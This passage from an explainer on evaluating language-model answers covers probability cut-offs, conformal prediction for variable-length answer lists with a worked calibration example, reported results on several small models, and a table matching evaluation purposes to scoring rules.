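Both methods list two options on average, but the variable-length lists contain the correct answer much more often. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, prove that if the probabilities are exactly right, using one probability cut-off for all questions, with suitable handling of ties, gives the fewest misses for any given average list length. This method is therefore never worse than listing a fixed number of answers, and it was also never worse in their experiments on images, which used estimated probabilities.

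The cut-off can be read as a penalty for each option listed. If a list earns 1 point for including the correct answer and loses a fixed amount for each option, an option is worth listing when its probability is higher than the penalty. If options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best list is A and B at a penalty of 0.25, A alone at 0.4 and empty at 0.6. If the model may list at most one option, this rule is equivalent to the open rubric, with the penalty as the threshold. The same rule can therefore reward a single answer, a shortlist or "I don't know", depending on the probabilities.

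A cut-off chosen this way depends on good calibration. Conformal prediction avoids that requirement by setting the cut-off from the model's results on questions with known answers. For a 95% target, it can work like this:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers and record the probability that the model gives to the correct option on each.
2. Use the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off.
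3. On a new question, list every option whose probability is at least the cut-off.

The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model gives its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 such probabilities. The list misses the correct option only if that probability is one of the five lowest, which happens 5% of the time (ignoring ties). Inaccurate probabilities make the lists longer but do not break the guarantee.

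*Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this method to three small models from 2024. The table gives the average number of options listed on four-option questions when the target was to include the correct answer 95% of the time. The lists included it 94.6% to 97.1% of the time.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 9B |
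|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| MMLU | 2.56 | 2.21 | 2.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.74 |

Two answers would usually be more than necessary for choosing a tool, but would probably fall well short of the target on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Llama 3's lists on TruthfulQA ruled out less than one option on average, so they would help a user very little.

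Shorter lists can also help the model itself. Vishwakarma and colleagues removed the options left off the shorter list and asked the question again. When Llama 3 had 15 tools to choose from, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.9%. On four-option MMLU questions, the three models' accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.1 points.

The 95% is an average over all questions, so a method could reach it by succeeding on 99% of easy questions and 91% of an equal number of hard ones. The 95% figure also applies only to questions from the same source as those used to set the cut-off. That condition failed when Moon moved from one set of trivia questions to another.

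Open questions are harder because the correct answer may not be among the model's samples. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, add an "everything else" entry to the list of answers when necessary. They estimate the probability of unseen answers from the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. If two of ten samples have such answers, the estimate is 20%.

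On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, their lists included "everything else" 16% of the time, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods using a similar number of samples. A list with that entry is accurate but gives the user little information, since the answer could be almost anything.

### Choosing a rule

Top-two credit suits a user who can check exactly two answers and does not mind which comes first. A proper score is better for measuring calibration, but it also depends on how hard the questions are, so it should appear beside the calibration error.

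| Purpose | Suitable rule | Problem with top-two credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for candidates | Variable lists with a coverage guarantee, reported with their average length | Allows two answers however easy or hard the question is |
| A single decision | Single-answer credit with a stated penalty for errors | Gives full credit when the wrong answer comes first |
| Measuring knowledge | Single-answer and second-choice accuracy, each compared with chance | Combines the two and includes lucky second guesses |
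| Measuring calibration | Brier or logarithmic score, plus calibration error | Ignores the probabilities |
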